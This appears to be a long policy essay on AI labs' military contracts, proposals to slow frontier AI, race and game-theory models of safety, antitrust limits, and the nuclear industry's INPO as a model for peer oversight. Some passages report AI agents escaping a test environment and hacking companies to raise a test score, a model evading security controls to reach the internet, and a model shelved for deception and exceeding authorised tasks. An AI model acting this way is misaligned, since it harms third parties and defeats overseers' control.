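The three leading labs publicly state nearly identical limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists both of Anthropic's red lines and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Google says it has the same red lines on weapons and surveillance, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

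The contracts differ more than the public statements, especially on weapons. OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. That policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not require a person to approve every shot. OpenAI says that later changes to law or policy won't loosen its contract, but this doesn't restrict anything the current policy already permits. The contract's main protection is that the model runs only in the cloud. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which is plausible for a drone that may lose its radio link but less convincing for a command system that picks targets from a data centre.

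On surveillance, OpenAI ended up close to Anthropic's position. Its original contract barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Three days after the deal, OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies. This addressed the gap Amodei had described. The new clause is broader than Anthropic's in one respect, because it covers surveillance of individuals as well as mass surveillance. But it bans only "intentional" surveillance and ties the ban to existing law, which leaves considerable room for legal dispute.

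Anthropic's old contract was weak on enforcement. Its limits existed only on paper, as the district court found, and the company could not see what the military asked Claude to do. OpenAI says it can check that nobody crosses its red lines, using software it controls and security-cleared engineers who work alongside the government. OpenAI's wording on weapons is looser, but if these checks work as described, it has a better chance of noticing a breach. However, outsiders cannot check how well the software performs on classified work, or whether an engineer inside a secret programme would object.

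Google appears to have weaker terms than OpenAI on both counts. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on aspirational language.

The September ruling creates a problem for OpenAI, which runs its own filters on the department's requests. If a supplier's ability to withhold a function is a security risk whatever its motive, OpenAI seems more exposed than Anthropic was. Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

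### Claude's part in military operations

Anthropic's two limits did not keep Claude out of military operations. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company raised concerns with Palantir, the defence software company that supplied Claude to the military, about the technology's role in the operation. The department was still using Claude in late April, during the war with Iran.

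Opponents of military AI can reasonably say that Anthropic's refusal looks narrow, because the company objects to machines that choose their own targets but its model assisted an armed raid abroad. The department had the opposite complaint. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about the operation raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software mid-mission.

Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation, and suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to this use of Claude. The reply is a reasonable answer to the department but not to opponents of military AI, because it confirms that Anthropic accepts most military work. Amodei listed operational planning among Claude's uses and called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence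 of democracy. The dispute therefore shows that Anthropic will defend two specific limits, but it reveals very little about whether the company is reluctant to take part in war.

### Why Anthropic refused and the others agreed

Legal form does not explain the split. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations with similar oversight, but they made opposite choices. Google and xAI, which belong to conventional companies, made the same choice as OpenAI. A company can also refuse military work without being a public benefit corporation. Google was an ordinary listed company in 2018 when it gave up Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the military.

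Staff opposition, including several resignations, strongly influenced Google's decision to let the Maven contract lapse. In 2026, close to 600 employees signed a letter against the classified deal, but management went ahead with it (Fortune, 2026). One difference is that OpenAI and xAI had already signed by then, so a refusal would have handed work to competitors.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in support of Anthropic. Their employers had signed with the department, so shared opinions among staff didn't lead the companies to act the same way. Anthropic's own staff may still have influenced it, because it recruits people for their belief in its mission and could have lost many of them by giving in. There is no public evidence that they forced the decision.

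Anthropic had the most to lose because its models were the most deeply embedded in classified work. If dependence on the contract had decided which company gave in, it would have been Anthropic. But being hard to replace also gives a supplier bargaining power. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and Amodei may have thought Hegseth would back down. For OpenAI and Google, the deals were a chance to take over work from a competitor.

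Leadership is a better explanation. Amodei had written about the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in January, before the ultimatum. OpenAI said it wanted to calm relations between the government and the labs, and it seems to have trusted existing law more. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the last offer contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". If Lewin is right that the companies saw much the same compromise, their leaders may have disagreed more about how far to trust this government with an ambiguous clause than about what AI should do. Leadership doesn't explain everything, though, since Sundar Pichai was Google's chief executive both when it promised not to build AI for weapons and when it dropped the promise.

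The government may also have responded as it did because Anthropic refused publicly. Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. It did so without a public fight and still got a classified contract two months later. This is consistent with Lin's finding that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, although Google's withdrawal was also a much smaller refusal than Anthropic's.

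With only four companies and one refusal, it is easy to find an explanation that fits. If we assigned traits to the four companies by tossing coins, one trait in eight, on average, would separate Anthropic perfectly from the other three. Anyone who tried a dozen such traits would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one that seemed to explain the split.

### How much one refusal can show

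Some critics of the labs had said they would change their minds if a lab gave up a major government contract on principle and stayed at the frontier. Anthropic has come close. Its agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, a small sum for a company of its size. But Amodei refused after Hegseth had threatened the designation, and Anthropic later estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the dispute.

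How much Anthropic's refusal should change anyone's opinion of it depends on how likely a lab without strong principles would have been to refuse. Suppose a principled lab would refuse 80% of the time and an ordinary one 20%. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that Anthropic was principled should then raise that to 50%. If the prospect of good publicity would lead an ordinary lab to refuse half the time, they should raise it only to 29%. The threats make the 20% refusal rate for an ordinary lab more plausible, since few companies would risk billions for publicity.

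Even a costly refusal mainly shows how firm a company is on the issue at stake. On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic also published the version of its safety framework that dropped its promise to pause. The company looks unusually stubborn about its commitments if judged only by the military dispute, and the opposite if judged only by the framework.

Luck also matters. If Michael and Amodei had settled on 4 March, when Michael thought they were very close, Anthropic would probably now look much like OpenAI. OpenAI signed a contract, but that is therefore weak evidence that it cares less about the limits, especially since it got some of them into the text.

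### Drug makers and executions

In the drug industry, individual refusals did grow into common practice. In January 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it. Hospira had planned to make the drug in Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that none would be available for executions. American states switched to pentobarbital, made by the Danish company Lundbeck. Lundbeck wrote to the states asking them to stop, and when this failed, it changed its distribution so that prisons could not buy the drug. The European Union restricted exports of such drugs in December 2011, and more than 20 companies eventually imposed their own controls. After Pfizer joined them in May 2016, no manufacturer with federal approval openly sold drugs for executions.

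Unlike the drug companies, the labs have mostly loosened their limits. All the companies in the first table relaxed their policies in 2024 and 2025, and Google's contract of April 2026 reportedly gave the government more control than OpenAI's had two months earlier. But the wording of the limits has spread, and the three leading labs now all say they oppose mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. These statements resemble Lundbeck's letters more than its distribution controls. The labs could still reach a common position, since the drug companies took more than five years to do so.

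The labs also have much less incentive to refuse than drug companies did. Supplying drugs for executions brought those companies very little revenue and a lot of bad publicity, and prisons had few ways to punish companies that refused. The defence department is a rich customer that has shown it will retaliate.

A refusal also restricts the customer only if every capable supplier refuses. If each of four labs had an independent 80% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only 41% of the time. Even if all four refused, the department could run a model with published weights that is only a few months behind the best. States similarly got around drug companies' refusals by buying from small pharmacies that mix drugs to order and by adopting other execution methods, including nitrogen gas.

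Legislation could bind every supplier at once, as the European export rules did for companies in the EU. Campaigners have asked Congress to include limits on military AI in the annual defence bill, including a rule giving a human operator at least five seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision. Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing any such limits.

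## Proposals to slow AI development, and what similarity does to competition

Like a refusal to sell to the military, a slowdown by one lab achieves little if the others carry on. In 2026 the heads of the three leading labs all asked for rules that would bind their competitors as well as themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI also unilaterally held back models and delayed training, so we can compare their statements with what they gave up.

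### Three models for a regulator

Within about five weeks in mid-2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, all three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release and the United States to set the terms. They disagreed about who should have final authority, and each based his plan on a different existing body.

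In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei chose the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as a model for regulating AI. A federal agency could block a release from the first day, but only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay. According to The Decoder, it would require developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and create a system for assigning evaluators so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

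Hassabis modelled his proposal on FINRA, which American stockbrokers fund and the government oversees. Labs would at first submit models for review voluntarily, but review could later become a condition of selling them. Altman's model was the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under his proposal, a forum led by the United States would certify countries as well as companies, and would use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

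A lab that failed a review would have to wait under Amodei's plan but could initially ignore the result under Hassabis's. Altman's forum would have the widest reach and would probably take the longest to set up. But these plans were mainly for checking models, so a lab that passed every check could still train its next model as fast as it liked.

### The employees' letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to get a higher score on a hacking test. A week later, employees of several labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and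 governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to wanted only the ability to pause later.

The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

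Support was uneven across the labs. A copy of the list saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 names, including 533 people who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Google employs far more people than Anthropic, so the share of its staff who signed must have been much smaller. It may be part of the reason that people feel safer signing a letter when their chief executive has signed it too.

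The letter also gives the labs' standard reason for not slowing down unilaterally. The text that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so.

### Amodei's September call and November plan

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in early September that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. Amodei went further in public on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought slowing down enough to gain "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk.

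He proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the call within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the labs their chips, opposed it, and Washington called it a hoax. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had given the administration's main argument: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

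On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published new proposals on the same day. The table sets them beside the earlier ones.

| Proposal | What would hold a model back | Who would decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, June | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | A government agency, using outside tests |
| Hassabis, mid-2026 | A failed review, once reviews became compulsory | A standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees |
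| Altman, mid-2026 | Lack of certification | An international forum led by the United States |
| Employees, July | Left open | Left open; governments would help build the tools |
| Amodei, September | Progress faster than agreed limits | Companies and democratic governments |
| Altman and Greg Brockman, 30 November | AI too far ahead of people, or safeguards not ready for the next step | Labs, by agreement on shared standards |
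| Amodei, 30 November | A waiting period; gains in ability without matching gains in safety | Government or licensed testers |

The November proposals limit different things, so a lab could obey either one while breaking the other. Amodei wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would limit the rate of progress but not how far it goes. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though those limits could rise as safeguards improve.

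None of the labs' leaders has promised a long, complete stop before competitors stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Altman spoke of a pause that rivals would join. Both positions are close to a conditional pause and fit the weaker safety frameworks that the labs had already adopted.

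### What the labs gave up

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. About two months later, in June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to everyone. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave up sales by waiting, but it had little reason to fear that a rival would overtake it in those two months.

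*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already interrupted some training during the summer. In September it paused training of its latest models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of poor results in alignment tests, including more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were level on the main index of ability.

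The shelved release is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay even when a rival is close. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI will give up a product customers want, because few businesses would pay for an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training may therefore have freed machines it needed anyway.

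Anthropic announced its largest set of measures with the November plan. It delayed pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable.

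Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait in Anthropic's voluntary rule absurdly short. He compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. If a runaway process took six more generations of models, as he assumes for the sake of argument, 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. In practice both delays would be shorter, since a lab could continue its research with older models while it waited. The rule is therefore better seen as a trial of the method than as protection.

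Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day the measures were announced. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or that the proposed law would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors.

Google DeepMind seems to have no comparable delay on record. Hassabis wrote a detailed proposal and endorsed Amodei's, but neither step required almost any sacrifice from the company. According to Constantin, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited the latest leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, which is what Amodei wants to slow. Google may have held models back without announcing it, but that would do little to reassure a rival.

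OpenAI shelved a model in September and had the second-ranked model in November, so the claim that no lab can slow down alone without falling behind is too strong. Nobody has tested a delay longer than the gap between the leading labs, which is about three months.

### Why close rivals take more risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why that gap matters. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

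A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's abilities and the second team is behind by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore overtakes if

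s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader can prevent this by choosing a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. A higher level would tempt the rival to take the lead by being reckless.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster, full enmity (e = 1) | Chance of disaster, half enmity (e = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |

A team can be careful and still win only if it has a clear lead. Similarity between teams has two opposite effects on risk. Similar ability means a small gap between them (Δ), which raises the risk. Similar values should make each team mind less if the other wins, which lowers *e* and therefore the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI are close in ability and have nearly interchangeable missions, but their founders parted on bad terms, so *e* may be higher than the mission statements suggest.

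Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases when teams know more about ability. The next table applies their formulas to teams with full enmity whose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What teams know | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's ability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
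| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

The AI labs roughly fit the bottom row, because independent companies rank their AI models within days of release. But the theoretical model covers only knowledge of ability. Knowledge of a rival's precautions could have the opposite effect, so an inspector would ideally report on a lab's safety without revealing how advanced its next AI model is.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race with one winner, while real labs release AI models every few months and can lose a round without going out of business. It also leaves out customers, regulators and staff who punish carelessness. Its rule that equal rivals abandon safety altogether is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to shelve an AI model while level with Anthropic. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, and the long restriction on Mythos, when Anthropic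 was well ahead in hacking, is consistent with that direction.

### Two labs that would each stop second

Axios calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, so neither would stop even if it knew that the other had. The labs' own statements describe a more hopeful situation, in which each would stop if the other did. Here is an example, with Lab A's payoff first in each pair.

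| | Lab B stops | Lab B continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A stops | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| Lab A continues | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B stops, A gets 10 by stopping and 7 by continuing, so it prefers to stop. If B continues, A gets 0 by stopping and 4 by continuing, so it prefers to continue. Both labs would like the 10 they get by stopping together, but a lab that stops alone gets 0, the worst result.

A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to stop. If that probability is *p*, stopping is worth 10*p* and continuing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Stopping is better only if *p* is above 4/7, about 57%. Two labs that each give the other an even chance of stopping will therefore both continue, although both would prefer that they both stop.

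Now suppose each lab has inspectors who would quickly report it if it carried on. A lab that stopped, wrongly trusting its rival to do the same, could start again before it fell far behind, so it would get 3 instead of 0. The lab that carried on would gain only a short lead, worth 5 instead of 7. Stopping is now worth 3 + 7*p* and continuing 4 + *p*, so a lab with the same motives as before will stop if it thinks there is more than a 17% chance that its rival will.

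Verification can also make cooperation work in a true prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each lab gets 10 if both stop, while a lab that secretly continues after the other stops gets 12 if it isn't caught and 5 if it is. The average payoff from cheating is then below 10 as long as the chance of being caught is above 2/7, or about 29%. Inspectors can therefore miss some violations, but they have to work fast, because a lab that can gain three months' progress in a few weeks may have won before anyone reads their report.

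This is why Amodei put evaluators first in September. Anthropic has since begun working with them, but it has mostly made itself visible to others. With the payoffs in the first table, that could be enough, because B does best by stopping if it can see that A has stopped, so A can safely go first. But if B's real payoff from continuing alone is 12, B will continue and A will get nothing, so going first makes sense only for a lab that is fairly sure what its rival wants.

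### Why similar firms find agreements easier

Economists who study cartels care about similarity for a different reason, which is that it makes collusion easier. Members of a cartel have to agree on terms that suit them all and then notice when someone cheats. George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treated detecting cheating as the main problem, since a firm that can cut prices secretly usually will. Firms with the same costs want roughly the same price, so they can agree more easily. If their products are the same, a lower price or a sudden gain in customers is easy to spot.

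Suppose two firms each earn 10 a year by keeping to an agreed price. A firm that undercuts the other earns 18 for one year, after which a price war leaves it with 4 a year. If it values each year's profit at a fraction δ of the previous year's, keeping the agreement pays when

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 4δ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.57

If one firm instead had much lower costs, so that it would still earn 8 a year in a price war, it would keep the agreement only if δ were at least 0.8. With δ at 0.7, the agreement would survive between the similar firms but collapse between the different ones.

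The same logic applies to an agreement on safety. A six-week delay would set two labs back about equally if their models, customers and rates of progress are alike, and the same tests can show whether each has kept its word. The leading labs' similarity therefore makes them more likely to reach an agreement, but also more dangerous if they don't. Their finances are less alike than their models, since Alphabet, unlike Anthropic, could live on advertising revenue through a long pause. Monitoring would also be harder than in most cartels, because a secret training run has no price for rivals to check and may leave no public trace until the model is released.

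Labs that don't join are a problem for any such agreement. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. If the American labs halved their pace and the Chinese labs kept theirs, the Chinese labs would catch up in 14 months. It would probably take longer, because followers learn from the leaders' models. Even so, Bessent's objection is a serious one to a slowdown of a year or two, though a very weak one to a slowdown of six weeks.

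### What competition law allows

American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on rivals who agree to fix prices or limit output. An agreement to delay new models could look a lot like a limit on output, and good intentions may not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors cannot defend such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

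The car industry shows why courts are suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment through an arrangement they had presented as cooperation on a shared problem. The companies settled without admitting guilt. Similar firms had found it easy to agree on the pace of a technology, and the government alleged that they used the agreement to delay a safeguard.

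Each lab can still delay its own model and hope that others follow, because acting alike without an agreement is not illegal. Labs can also lobby together for a law, and the courts protect this lobbying even when the law would restrict competition. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Shared safety tests carry much less legal risk than shared release dates, especially if outside evaluators keep each lab's commercial plans from the others.

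A joint promise to stop training for a year could raise antitrust problems, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every frontier lab would remove the need for an agreement. It would also let the government watch for what competition authorities fear, that people who meet to discuss safety will go on to discuss prices. Google and Microsoft already own stock in Anthropic, so they have less reason than most rivals to undercut it.

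### Whether the proposals protect the companies that made them

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a cool reception outside Anthropic. The worry is that large labs already have the lawyers and security teams to comply with complicated regulations, while start-ups do not. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*, Sacks also objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, which he said was about a hundredth of what leading models use. If his figure is right, a rule with that threshold would cover many companies far from the frontier.

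The charge is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Costly paperwork for everyone above a low threshold would help incumbents. A waiting period for only the strongest models would mostly burden the labs that asked for it, and would give everyone else time to catch up. Parekh describes the November plan as applying only to companies at or near the frontier. Two things would test the charge: where Congress sets the threshold, and whether the labs object to a high one.

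Karpf (2026) makes a simpler objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that the leading company should not decide how fast every lab develops AI. A slowdown that freezes the current ranking would benefit whichever lab is first. But Altman backed the September call while Anthropic was, in Karpf's words, "beating OpenAI at its own game", and a lab that is behind has little selfish reason to freeze the ranking.

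### Whether one careful leader is better than several equals

In the race model, the safest arrangement short of cooperation is for one team to be far ahead. Some people conclude that a careful lab should try to extend its lead, and Amodei holds a version of this view. He argues that a leading lab has more influence in moving the others towards good practice. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits the main difficulty, which is that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

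If none of the labs sped up, they might all reach a dangerous level of ability in 24 months. Now suppose a careful lab speeds up and gets there in 21. If its rivals still need 24, it has three months to study the dangerous model before anyone else has one, and those months are probably worth more than three months of earlier research on weaker models. If its rivals copy some of its methods and arrive after 22.5 months, it has only six weeks, and the rest of the world has lost six weeks of preparation. The argument for a single leader therefore depends on how well that leader can keep its methods secret. It probably can't keep them secret for long, because staff move freely among the labs and the lead changes every few months.

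The case for a careful lab taking the lead also depends on picking the right lab, because one that is wrong about its own carefulness does more damage when it is ahead. OpenAI's founders wanted to get ahead of Google for much the same reason that Anthropic's founders later wanted to get ahead of OpenAI.

Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argued in a letter to former colleagues that the company cannot easily set an example to rivals it has "alienated", EconoTimes reported. Zarkesh wants communication and shared standards among the labs, and warns that combining frontier research with hostility towards competitors could make the whole field less safe.

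Competitors copied Anthropic's safety framework, and Altman endorsed Amodei's September essay almost at once, so bad relations have not prevented imitation or public agreement. But neither step required much sacrifice. Interrupting training requires more. OpenAI did so in the summer and Anthropic in November, and neither has publicly credited the other. Zarkesh's point matters most for a pause that lasts longer than a few weeks. In the two-lab example, a lab will carry on if it thinks its rival has a 50% chance of stopping, but will stop if it thinks the chance is 60%. Insults between chief executives could easily shift a lab's estimate by that much, though the difference would matter much less if there were inspectors.

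## Nuclear power operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power companies have sent inspectors into one another's plants for more than forty years. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and by the end of that year the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to check on them all. The sector is a useful comparison for AI because it has few operators (26 companies ran all 104 American reactors in 2010), they share a basic technology, and an accident at one harms the rest. The companies accepted INPO's oversight because of this shared risk, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

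### How differently the companies ran their plants

Before the accident, the companies had little to do with one another. In Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), officials remembered each company as an "island unto itself". The quotation appears in the Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, which examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

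This isolation was dangerous. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same make of reactor as Three Mile Island, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wanted to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island, where operators made the same mistake 18 months later.

The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, told the industry to collect and study operating experience from every plant. The commission also said in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* that the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence", because obeying government rules does not guarantee safety. It argued in the chapter on the regulator, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, that the sheer number of rules had drawn companies'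 attention to compliance and away from safety.

*Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) measured how much plants differed, using unplanned shutdowns at 47 plants from 1976 to 1991. Most of these shutdowns begin with a scram, a rapid insertion of the control rods that strains the equipment and can set off further failures. The paper estimated each plant's risk of an unplanned shutdown while it was running, adjusting for recent refuelling and repairs.

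Between 1976 and 1979, the riskiest plant was more than eight times as risky as the safest. Brunswick 2 in North Carolina and Cooper in Nebraska were General Electric reactors of about the same size and age, yet Brunswick 2's risk was four times Cooper's. Reactors that shared a site and an operator were much more alike, with no significant difference in 10 of 11 cases. This suggests that management mattered a lot, although reactors on one site usually had the same design.

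### How INPO works

Much of INPO's power comes from making each company's performance known to its peers. The Oil Spill Commission describes the process as it was in 2010:

1. About 20 inspectors visit each site every two years. A third work for INPO permanently, a third are on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that one visit. They spend two weeks on the plant's data, two weeks on site and one or two weeks on the report.
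2. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5 and gives its findings only to the company's chief executive and the site's managers. It posts useful lessons on a private website for other plants, without naming the site.
3. Once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the sites that got a 1.
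4. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, looks at the grades and charges the better sites lower premiums. A company that left INPO would risk losing its cover.
5. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. The NRC also does its own inspections and can order a plant to close.

Between 80% and 90% of sites get a 1 or a 2, so the pressure falls mainly on the few at the bottom. The chairman of one power company told Claims Journal (2010) that chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success. Operators also have a financial reason to care about a weak competitor, because federal law makes all of them contribute to compensation after a large accident. This in effect makes the companies one another's insurers, as Devanney argues in a blog post that strongly favours INPO.

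INPO made its reputation with the Peach Bottom case, which also shows why it needs a regulator. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Pennsylvania plant, including staff asleep at work. Letters and extra visits achieved little until the NRC shut the plant down in 1987. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan to restart it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

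### What happened to the average and to the spread

David and colleagues' estimates cover the same plants before the accident and well after it.

| Risk of an unplanned shutdown | 1976–1979 | 1986–1991 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Riskiest plant | 2.13 | 1.17 |
| Safest plant | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Mean | 1.09 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.41 | 0.43 |

*A risk of 1 is the geometric mean for 1976–1979. The last three rows are recalculated from the estimates for the 46 plants that ran in both periods.*

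Average risk fell by nearly half, and the typical run between shutdowns of any kind rose from 26 days to 53. The gap between the best and worst plants also nearly halved. Of the 15 plants that had been riskiest, 12 improved significantly, compared with 3 of the 15 safest.

However, the differences between plants relative to the average, measured by the coefficient of variation, hardly changed. The coefficient is a fair measure here because a shutdown rate has a true zero. Its real value may have fallen slightly, since the later estimates are less precise. The coefficient alone does not show the large improvement in safety. In a sector where one accident harms everyone, the fall in the worst plants' risk matters more than whether the plants became alike.

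The plants' risk ranking also changed. In the later period, the four riskiest reactors were the two at Turkey Point in Florida and the two at Peach Bottom, none of which had been among the ten riskiest earlier.

Shutdowns are an imperfect guide to the danger of a meltdown. Three Mile Island 1, the twin of the reactor that melted, ranks safest in the table for 1976–1979, even though it had the same valve flaw.

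The industry also became more productive. According to Claims Journal, its reactors ran about 60% of the time one year after the accident and more than 90% by 2010. These figures are averages, so they don't show whether the spread between plants kept narrowing after 1991.

### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing

INPO and the NRC's reforms began within about a year of each other and covered every plant, so no plant had one without the other. Both pushed for better training. Companies had 12 full control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, while the number of reactors grew by only two-thirds. In the late 1980s the NRC also kept several plants closed for years.

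Regulation probably had a separate effect. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences took 10% longer to review went on to have about 4% fewer reportable safety events. The result held after applying many statistical controls, but reactors with longer reviews may still have differed in ways the controls didn't account for.

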